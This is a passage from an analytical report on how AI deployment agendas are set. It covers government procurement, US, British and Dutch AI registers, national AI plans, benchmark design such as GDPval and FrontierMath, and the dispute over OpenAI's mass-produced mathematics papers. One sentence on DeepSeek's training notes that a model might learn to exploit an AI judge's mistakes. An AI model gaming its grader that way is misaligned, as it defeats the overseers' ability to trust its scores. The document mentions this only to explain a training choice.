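Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, object to treating these decisions as ordinary purchases. Designing a machine learning system involves choosing its target variable, its training data, what it optimizes and how staff interact with it. When a government uses the system, these choices can determine how the government treats people, which, they argue, makes them policy. If an agency sets such a policy directly, American administrative law generally expects it to use relevant expertise, give reasons, and allow public participation and political oversight. But public purchasing mostly falls outside those procedures. Its own rules promote values such as price, competition and fairness to bidders, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency can therefore adopt a vendor's policy choices without anyone having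 to justify them in public.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a risk score for defendants that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly over how it took gender into account. The state said COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but the courts could not establish how the system used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about how to treat gender when it acquired the system, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor.

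They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested public records on six algorithmic programmes used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and details of how developers had built it. Most of the government bodies had no "record of what problems the models were supposed to address" or of how they would measure success. A missing record does not prove that nobody discussed these questions, and the requests predate the current generation of AI. Even so, if agencies cannot say what problem a system was for, it is hard to see how anyone could have compared that problem with others.

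The argument would matter in practice for the hypothetical city benefits office. If the office simply buys a model for finding overpayments, a rival vendor might be able to challenge the contract, but the advice charity could not. If the city treats the purchase as policy, the charity could comment on the plan and submit its own proposal, and the office would have to give a reason for its choice. The office could still choose overpayments, but it would have considered the charity's proposal first.

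Mulligan and Bamberger want these procedures mainly for design choices that limit an agency's future discretion or settle a question of values, not for every technology purchase, according to *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* in The Regulatory Review. This narrower scope addresses the objection that the procedures would slow down purchases that already take too long. A model that decides which families to investigate would probably involve such choices, while a spelling checker rarely would. General-purpose models are harder to classify, because an agency may buy a writing assistant that staff are using a year later to summarize the evidence in benefit appeals.

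The procedures could also come too late, because an agency has usually decided to use a model by the time it examines the model's design. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) recall their earlier observation that policymakers have no venue for discussing whether to use technology for a given purpose.

Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. Tempe, Arizona, made such a review mandatory in 2023. In one of the seven cities, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Under city policy, this answer was unacceptable, and the director had the authority to stop the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor had not met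 the city's standards.

Some cities' reviewers can assess a project from a statement of its purpose, before anyone has chosen a product. At that stage they could ask what other problems the department had considered, or whether it needed AI. But the review begins when an employee asks to use AI, so reviewers can't consider an idea that a caseworker mentioned to a supervisor and then dropped. Interviews with the officials who handle these requests miss such ideas too, because officials can describe only the requests they receive. The caseworker could describe the dropped idea, and a charity whose letter went unanswered could describe what it had written, but none of these studies set out to find such people.

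## Government registers and national AI plans

Some governments publish lists of AI uses across their whole administration, while interviews reach a few dozen officials at a time. The largest list comes from the United States, where federal agencies must report their uses each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Each entry is a use case, one stated purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI.

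### What the 2025 US inventory contains

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, by the think tank Brookings (2026), counts only 41 agencies, probably because some agencies submitted a report but had no individual uses to list. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only everyday tasks done with commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot.

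The table uses counts from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the inventory from OMB's own file.

| Topic | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Administrative functions | 424 | 12% |
| IT | 394 | 11% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health and medical | 272 | 8% |
| Service delivery | 150 | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 131 | 4% |
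| Benefits processing | 56 | 2% |
| Other topics, or no topic given | 1,141 | 32% |

Administration and IT together account for more entries than science, but the topics are too broad to show what problem an agency chose. "Benefits processing", for example, would cover both a model that finds overpayments and one that finds families who have not claimed benefits they are owed.

Most of the uses were not yet in regular service. Agencies listed 1,479 as pre-deployment, 440 as pilots, 1,040 as deployed and 314 as retired, and gave no usable stage for the remaining 338. The inventory is therefore closer to a list of what agencies plan to deploy than to a list of working systems, which makes it more useful here.

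OMB also asked whether agencies had bought each system, built it themselves or done some of both. More than half of the entries have no answer, partly because OMB did not require one for early-stage projects. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) looked only at entries for which agencies had to answer, and found that 34.1% were in-house projects, 37.3% came from vendors or contractors, and 26.1% were a combination. Brookings found that outside firms had a part in 72% of the deployed uses with a known source, while projects not yet deployed were split about evenly between in-house work and contracting. Brookings considers it possible that agencies can build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service, or that agencies started building more for themselves only recently.

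Readers can't tell from any of these answers whose idea the system was. An agency would report a purchase the same way whether it looked for a product to meet its own need or a vendor approached it, the two routes GAO distinguished.

### High-impact uses and stated benefits

Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Department of Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled only two high-impact.

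VA's count of 215 probably reflects the serious uses that come with running hospitals, but it also partly reflects how VA classifies its systems. Agencies apply the high-impact label themselves, and not always consistently. Das and colleagues found two 2025 entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The researchers also traced into 2025 272 uses that agencies had listed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, and found that 44 now fell outside the high-impact category. Twenty-eight of the 44 moved directly to "not high-impact". OMB required no explanation for that change, and agencies gave none for 18 of the 28.

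The high-impact label also determines how much an agency has to disclose. OMB asks about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses, and agencies left many of those answers blank. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, a total that includes uses still in development.

Agencies also had to describe the benefits they expected. Das and colleagues searched 2,821 of these answers for keywords. Words about efficiency, such as "faster" or "workload", appeared in 44.7% of them, words about accuracy or consistency in 15.0%, access to services in 5.7%, and equity or fairness in 0.5% (13 answers). A keyword search is crude, and an expected benefit is not necessarily the reason someone picked the project. But the gap is very large, which suggests that saving time or money is the easiest way for officials to justify an AI project, even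 without a formal rule like the one in the hypothetical city benefits office.

Some agencies cited staff shortages. In one entry, the Justice Department wrote that "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". OMB did not ask whether the office had considered hiring, so readers can't tell whether anyone proposed it.

### Why reports of growth range from 70% to 105%

News reports gave different figures for the growth in federal AI use. Government Executive reported an increase of 105%, while FedScoop's headline was *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Both used the same total for 2025, but Government Executive compared it with a 2024 count of 1,757. That count seems to be an earlier figure, since OMB's consolidated file for 2024 has 2,133 entries. Measured from 2,133, the increase is 69%.

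Much of the increase came from NASA, which reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in NASA's strategy or its actual use of AI, and that the agency was now including research and development projects it had not reported before. Without NASA, the federal total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. NASA's entries also made science the most common topic in the inventory, so readers could mistake the change in reporting for a shift in the government's attention to science.

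The Department of Energy had this problem before NASA did. Its list grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research. The list shrank the next year, then grew by 330% to 340 entries in 2025. The remaining 51% may include similar changes at other agencies, so it is not a reliable measure of new uses either.

Following individual projects would measure growth better, but many entries have no identifier that carries over between years. Das and colleagues matched entries by title, description and office, checked the doubtful pairs by hand, and linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. The other 2,279 entries in 2025 have no known predecessor. Some are surely new, but others will be old projects that an agency renamed, split up or had never reported.

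There is some evidence of real growth in federal agencies' use of generative AI. For GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), auditors asked 11 agencies to confirm which of their listed AI uses involved generative AI. The number rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while the agencies' total listed uses only about doubled, from 571 to 1,110. Better reporting alone would probably not have raised one type of use so much faster than the rest, especially as chatbots had only recently become widely available.

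### What the inventory leaves out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies to submit an AI inventory, so the military's Maven system for identifying targets need not be listed. Other agencies leave out most basic and applied research, and AI that is part of a national security system. They can also withhold entries from the public version where the law allows, though not to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA. According to Brookings, the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025.

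Another gap is in how agencies report their use of general-purpose models. They may report 20 common tasks collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports and writing code. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the separate file for these tasks named Microsoft Copilot, but the file doesn't describe any individual use. If a caseworker chooses to use Copilot to summarize a family's file, the public record of that choice will be at most a tick next to "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report".

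The inventory's main weakness as evidence about agendas is that it starts too late. OMB asks agencies, "What problem is the AI intended to solve?" but they answer after they have settled on AI. OMB doesn't ask who suggested the use, what else the agency considered, or which proposals it turned down. In 2024, agencies could list a use as "initiated" once somebody had expressed a need for it and documented its purpose. The 2025 instructions define the earliest stage as development or acquisition, so an agency that rejects a proposal before then has nothing to report.

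Agencies must report a project that they listed one year and then dropped, but only once. Das and colleagues could trace 543 uses that were in pre-deployment in 2024, and agencies had retired 128 of them (23.6%) by 2025. The inventory has no field for who stopped a project or why. When Homeland Security updated its list in July 2026, it retired Hurricane Score, which immigration officials had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who had analysed the federal inventory, could only guess that the tool had not helped in the way the agency intended.

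Internal documents can supply some of what the registers leave out. In emails from May 2025, an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) worried that different teams were working separately on AI solutions to the same backlog in CHAMPVA, a health benefits programme for some veterans' families. To save scarce resources, the official wanted future proposals to go through one person, who would gain some power over which solutions others saw. A finished inventory entry would list the solution adopted, but not the competing ones or the change in who controlled them.

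### The blank vendor fields

AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found a vendor's name or some other text for 115 of the 445 high-impact uses and nothing for the other 330. The blanks do not show that agencies built those 330 systems themselves, because OMB asks for a vendor's name only where one applies and does not require it for projects still in development. A blank could mean that there was no vendor, that the agency did not yet have to name one, or that it left out an answer it should have given.

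Even completed fields are not always informative. The FBI listed the vendor of three licence plate readers as "AI Service Provider". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wrote "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for several facial recognition systems. An Energy Department laboratory entered "Python", a programming language.

One of the inventory's better answers concerns Mobile Fortify, an identity-checking tool. ICE explained that the technology company NEC was a vendor to Customs and Border Protection, and that ICE used the system through that agency without its own contract. A researcher could ask both agencies who first proposed sharing it. For most of the 445 uses, the inventory gives researchers less to start from.

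Agencies can also remove information they once published. VA's 2024 entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score listed the model's data, including diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features. In 2025 VA left those fields blank, although Das and colleagues found no indication that the system had changed.

An inventory helps mainly with the last part of the four-part test for nondecisions, which is finding a comparable place that considered the same idea. If one agency's benefits office uses AI to find unclaimed benefits, a researcher can ask why a similar office does not. The inventory cannot establish that anyone at the second office wanted such a model, or that anyone kept it off the agenda, so the researcher has to find that evidence in complaints, emails and minutes.

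### British and Dutch registers

The British government's guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) covers algorithmic tools that public bodies use in decisions affecting members of the public. An early version, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, has fields for the tool's purpose, its benefits and the justification for using it, and the alternatives considered, where applicable. Version 2.1 of the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* has fields for the organization, the team and the "senior responsible owner".

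The British register comes closer than the American inventory to recording a choice. The US form has no field for alternatives, and it identifies a contact only by an email address, which agencies may replace with a general one in the public version. But the British field for alternatives may still miss the ones that matter most. For example, a benefits office that uses a model to find overpayments could truthfully report that it had considered hiring more investigators instead. It would have less reason to mention that a charity wanted it to look for unclaimed benefits, because that was a different project. The senior responsible owner is accountable for the tool but may have taken it over from the person who proposed it.

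The Dutch register has fields for legal basis and risks. The legal basis can lead a reader to the law that created the task, but it does not show who thought of using AI for it. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, found that about 91% of the systems in the Dutch register were operational, so it contains few projects still under consideration.

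Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national and international sources covering 72 countries. Every source listed the responsible organization, but only two had fields for risks and only the American one had a field for appeals. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information they looked for, but agencies had filled in an average of 54.9% of it, while Argentina's covered five and was complete.

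Registers also differ in size for reasons unrelated to how much AI a government uses. The Netherlands had 1,507 records and Britain 133, even though Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) had announced a broad requirement to publish. An international repository listed 168 Dutch systems, and Das and Guha could confirm only nine of them in the Dutch national register. Their matching will have missed some, but the overlap is so small that neither list can be close to complete. The absence of a use from a register is very weak evidence that the government never considered it.

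### Governments that name the problems themselves

Registers mostly record choices that separate offices have already made. In a national plan, the central government can instead name the problems first and then direct money and staff towards them.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, using the US Department of Energy's laboratories, computers and data. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges of national importance. It named the fields they had to span, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies to expand it. The department published 26 challenges in February 2026.

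The president set the fields, the energy secretary wrote the first list of problems, and other agencies could suggest additions through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy. The science adviser was well placed to block a suggestion. The order did not require anyone to consult the public before choosing problems. Companies had a closer relationship with the project. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The agreements gave the companies a channel to the department before the list was published, but they do not prove that the companies influenced it.

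A scientist with a problem outside the named fields could still apply for other funding, or try to fit the problem into one of those fields. AI research on untreated pain, for example, might be presented as biotechnology. The order provides for an annual review, so the list should come up for revision around early 2027. The energy secretary will again lead the process. The rejected suggestions would be worth comparing with the accepted ones, if the government ever releases them.

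China's AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, the country's cabinet, is much broader. It names six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. Its targets are for new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the work, while ministries and local governments are supposed to adapt the plan to their own conditions. The plan does not name the people or organizations consulted on the choice of areas.

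The six areas are so broad that they rule out very little. The percentages may influence officials more, because they reward adoption. The plan does not define the penetration rate, but a province might count the share of hospitals that use an AI agent. A hospital with an agent for billing would then count the same as one with an agent that finds patients in pain, and a hospital that hired more nurses would not count at all. An official who has to report progress by 2027 would do best to promote whatever hospitals can install quickly. The central government would then be leaving hospitals and vendors to choose the problem, while making it harder for them to choose something other than AI.

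The Genesis Mission sets a list of problems and leaves researchers to find ways of solving them, whereas AI Plus sets a level of AI use and leaves local officials considerable freedom to decide what the AI is used for. Because both plans are published, outsiders can at least see what the government has chosen, which they can rarely do for a hospital or a city.

### Public attention and the agenda of AI policy

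A government's plans depend partly on what its policymakers think AI policy is about. In *Looking through a Policy Window with Tinted Glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff coded 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government had collected between 2016 and 2020. He used Kingdon's framework of problems, proposals and politics to identify the problems the documents described and the solutions they offered.

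Ethics came up often, which Schiff regards as a real change from older technology policy. But the events and statistics that the documents cited as evidence of problems mostly concerned the economy or competition with other countries. Broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific proposals. The documents also called for more public participation but offered solutions that left experts in charge. Schiff suggests that some ethical proposals were technically difficult or unacceptable to policymakers, and that agencies had limited authority to act on them.

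In *Framing Contestation and Public Influence on Policymakers* (2024), Schiff tested whether the public leads policymakers' attention or follows it. He collected about five million Twitter posts about AI by members of the public, along with posts about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to early 2021. He used time-series models to estimate whether changes in one group's posts helped predict later changes in the other's, beyond what the second group's own earlier posts predicted.

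Public attention to AI in general came before attention from Congress. When Schiff separated the posts by subject, this held only for AI's economic side, not for ethics. The method shows which came first but can't rule out a common cause, such as a news story that ordinary users picked up a day before politicians did. Twitter users are also not typical of the public.

Both studies examine what governments discuss and propose to do about AI. This agenda affects deployment indirectly, because legislators who think of AI as an economic matter may be more willing to fund uses that promise growth or savings. Nobody has shown a link between Schiff's findings and the 13 answers about fairness in the 2025 inventory, and the documents he coded are at least five years older than the inventory. A member of Congress can post about AI often without affecting which model a benefits office buys. To show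 that public attention changes deployment, a study would have to trace a specific public demand into an agency's budget or specification, and neither of Schiff's datasets includes budgets or specifications.

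## Research, benchmark and investment data on what developers pursue

A government can choose which problem to solve, but it usually has to use models that someone else trained. The companies that develop general-purpose models decide which tasks those models should do well, often before any hospital or benefits office has written a proposal. Because committees are much more likely to approve an idea if a working product already exists, developers partly decide what other organizations use AI for.

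### From training tasks to products

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, then trains it further on particular tasks. In one common method, reinforcement learning, someone has to choose the tasks and a grader to score the model's attempts. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers have good reason to choose tasks whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed automatic tests. For this training, DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model as the judge, because the model being trained might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

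Human graders cost far more than automatic tests. In *GDPval*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested AI models on professional work. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work by a model, which cost about $86 in wages. At that rate, grading 100,000 attempts would cost $8.6 million, compared with $1,000 for an automatic test costing one cent per attempt. Untreated pain would be even harder to grade, since ward notes often leave it out.

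This gap is getting smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Developers can therefore automate some grading even when a task has no single right answer. But they need experts' judgements to check the grader, and somebody has to decide which professions' experts to pay.

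The same preference affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board judges how notable they are, but a problem gets in only if a computer can verify a solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the first set leaned toward combinatorics and number theory because the organization happened to find the most problems of this kind there. This is a fairly innocent case of mobilization of bias, since the skew could arise without anyone preferring those fields, and Epoch AI wants to keep the topics diverse as the set grows.

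Other companies then build products around what the models do well. A developer's choice of problems doesn't rule out progress on others, because abilities carry over between tasks. A model trained to find errors in software may also get better at finding contradictions in a patient's file. But nobody may have measured how well it does this, which is a problem for the nurses. A vendor selling a coding assistant can show customers a published score, while one selling a pain product would have to design and pay for its own test.

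### How GDPval chose its tasks

OpenAI built GDPval to measure what AI might do to the economy before the effects appear in statistics on jobs or growth. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if an AI model classified at least 60% of its tasks in a Labor Department database as digital. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

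After OpenAI chose the occupations, professionals from each one wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

Ranking occupations by total wages favours well-paid work. Suppose one million analysts earn $80,000 each and two million care assistants earn $35,000 each. The analysts' wages total $80 billion and the assistants' $70 billion, so the analysts rank higher even though there are half as many of them. People who look after relatives without pay have total wages of zero, so they would rank last even if there were twenty million of them.

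Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge several exclusions, including manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. They do not mention unpaid work, which their selection rule automatically excludes. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people worldwide do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work every day. Some of this work is digital, such as appealing against a benefits decision or keeping track of a parent's hospital appointments. A medical secretary's task might test similar skills, but from the hospital's side rather than the family's.

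GDPval also assigns each task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. If a nurse spends two hours finding patients in untreated pain and two hours tidying a spreadsheet, both tasks get the same dollar value. The method is a reasonable way to estimate labour costs, but it does not measure how much the work matters to a patient.

The tasks normally come with full instructions that specify what needs doing. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to infer the context. The main test therefore leaves out most of the work of deciding what to work on, which is a large part of many jobs.

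A benchmark can influence development as well as measure it. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often lost to the human experts because of formatting errors, so they wrote instructions telling it to check its documents. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the rate at which experts preferred its work rose by five percentage points. The researchers suggested that further training could bring more gains. If OpenAI had included the paperwork of family carers, the same kind of testing might have exposed faults that matter to them.

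### Who chose 4,000 mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results, equal to about 9% of the problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with complete, computer-checked proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

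In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI did not say who had chosen the 4,000 problems. Mathematicians had posed such problems over many years, but the model was internal, so OpenAI controlled which ones it attempted. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Many mathematicians could probably have paid that to try a problem of their own, but they did not have access to the model.

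The 9% success rate also depends on how OpenAI selected the problems. The same model would have solved a larger share if OpenAI had picked only problems that looked within reach.

Mathematicians had begun objecting before the October release, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argued that AI companies were harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which others then spent years explaining and simplifying. An AI model can produce a solution without anybody doing that work. The complaint resembles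 the one about the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, because in both cases somebody improved the measure without necessarily improving what it stood for.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, but some disagreed with it. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that the mathematical community can interpret an AI's proofs as it does difficult human ones. Pachter, in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), agreed that the companies' goals were misaligned but said the same of the mathematics community, which in his view had not nurtured its students and ideas with great care.

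After OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, they chose to form an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that the group's nine members took no payment and that nobody else joined their conversations. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked AI companies, among other things, to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It said companies that continued should explain how they had chosen the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve.

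OpenAI took some of this advice. It released the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It did not agree to stop testing, and said continuing would help it develop better tools for scientists. It also said it was working to release the model.

OpenAI received the mathematicians' request and openly turned it down, so this was not a nondecision. AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company. Some of the world's best-known mathematicians could therefore change how OpenAI published its results but not stop it from attempting the problems. Ward nurses would presumably have less influence over which tasks a developer chooses.

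Reactions to the October release were mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find a technique he had used in creative solutions to two very different problems. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his new identities. Aaronson has a point, since mathematicians don't normally need permission to solve each other's problems. The Fields medallists' objection is stronger because it concerns what the solutions are for.

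The release may also influence what mathematicians work on next. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. AGMAI had recommended that existing nonprofit institutions decide how to distribute such money, so that AI companies would not direct the work. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the group warned after the release that mathematical research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs". Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends partnerships between universities, industry and government that are "guided by the mathematics community". Such partnerships would give mathematicians a say in choosing problems, though a company would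 still have to agree to one.

### Papers, patents and investment

Companies influence the subjects of AI research well beyond mathematics. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared universities and companies by staff, computing power and output. About 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. The share of leading AI conference papers with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

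Later figures show a similar pattern. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reported that industry's share of notable models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, although universities still produced more of the most-cited papers. These numbers show who has the resources to build large models, but not who chose a given topic. A company researcher may have joined a professor's existing project, and a professor with no company co-author may have picked a topic because a company would pay for the computing.

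Research papers seldom explain why their authors chose a problem. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15% connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Researchers may have had reasons they did not write down, so these figures are better evidence of what the field expects authors to justify than of their motives.

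In *Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology* (2025), Kalluri and colleagues studied how computer-vision research is applied. They collected about 19,000 papers from a leading conference in the field, which develops software to interpret images, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. They read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. They also searched the larger collection for terms related to surveillance and found that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

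Part of that increase reflects growth in the field. A citation also doesn't establish that the authors intended or expected the use in the patent, and many patents never become products. But a research community can contribute to surveillance without any of its members intending to. Kalluri and colleagues found that papers often called people "objects". This wording makes it easy to miss that a method for tracking objects will track people, and a reviewer who judges only whether the method works has no reason to consider that use.

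Investment figures are a closer guide to what developers plan to deploy, because investors expect products that will sell. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025. The Stanford report breaks down private investment in 2024 by purpose. The largest category was AI infrastructure, research and governance, at about $37 billion, followed by data management at about $17 billion and health care at about $11 billion.

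The largest category is the least informative about how AI is used, because the same data centre can run a billing system or a search for untreated pain. The health figure is similarly unclear, since it may include both companies that help hospitals collect payments and companies that help nurses. Like the federal inventory, these totals omit rejected proposals, which a researcher would have to look for in investment firms' emails.

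### Can profit pick the wrong problems?

Even with complete data on investment, someone would have to judge whether the money was going to the right places. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into creating new tasks for them. One reason they give is that a wage can be higher than the value of what the worker would produce elsewhere.

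Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and, if dismissed, would find work worth $20 an hour. Software can do the clerk's job for $25 an hour. The employer saves $5 an hour by switching, but the economy loses $5 an hour because the $25 spent on software frees labour worth only $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that the US tax system favours spending on equipment over spending on workers, and that a few large technology companies with a strong interest in automation lead much of the research. They think AI could instead give teachers and nurses new abilities, and that too little effort goes into such uses.

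In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that because redistribution is costly and incomplete, it can be better for a government to steer innovation towards technologies that raise demand for workers, especially poorly paid ones. If it could compensate everyone who lost out at no cost, it could let companies develop whatever was most productive. The case for steering grows as technology reduces the value of labour, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they conclude, redistribution works better, and innovation should aim at people's well-being more than at their productivity.

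These arguments are theoretical and do not identify a particular misdirected product. They also require someone to judge which technologies are socially valuable, and officials may judge badly or listen to the companies with the most lobbyists. A defender of the market could add that developers compete for customers, so an unmet need is an opportunity for one of them.

General-purpose models strengthen the argument that AI can meet many small needs without anyone steering developers toward them, because adapting an existing model can cost much less than building one. Suppose 10,000 families would each pay $5 for help finding benefits they have not claimed. No company will spend $500,000 building a system from scratch for $50,000 in sales, but a company could make a profit if adapting an existing model costs $20,000. A charity could also adapt one, or the families could ask a free chatbot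 themselves.

But the price of a model is only one obstacle. The families still need the benefits office's records to get reliable answers, and the office controls those records, just as a hospital controls its ward notes. Vendors also respond to demand in proportion to what people can spend, and inside an organization they learn of it only through whoever does the buying.

### What people use the models for

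If users really choose what AI is used for, their uses should differ from the work that developers and investors value most, and there is quite good evidence of this among consumers. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere used software to classify more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Family carers can ask ChatGPT how to appeal against a benefits decision, even though they may have had no place in GDPval.

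Anthropic's data look quite different. Its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, based on conversations from November 2025, found that computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of use on its Claude website and app, and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. This fits better with the idea that training on checkable tasks determines what companies build. But programmers may simply want a lot of help and be able to pay for it, and Anthropic may have trained Claude for them because they were already good customers.

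The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's study left out business accounts and programmers who connect to its models through other software, which lowers its share for programming. Neither company's data can separate what people want from what the models do well. Carers who give up after one useless answer, or who never ask because they don't expect an answer, leave little or no trace in the data, even if they want help. The companies could test for this by checking whether people make more of the requests that models handle badly after a new version improves at them.

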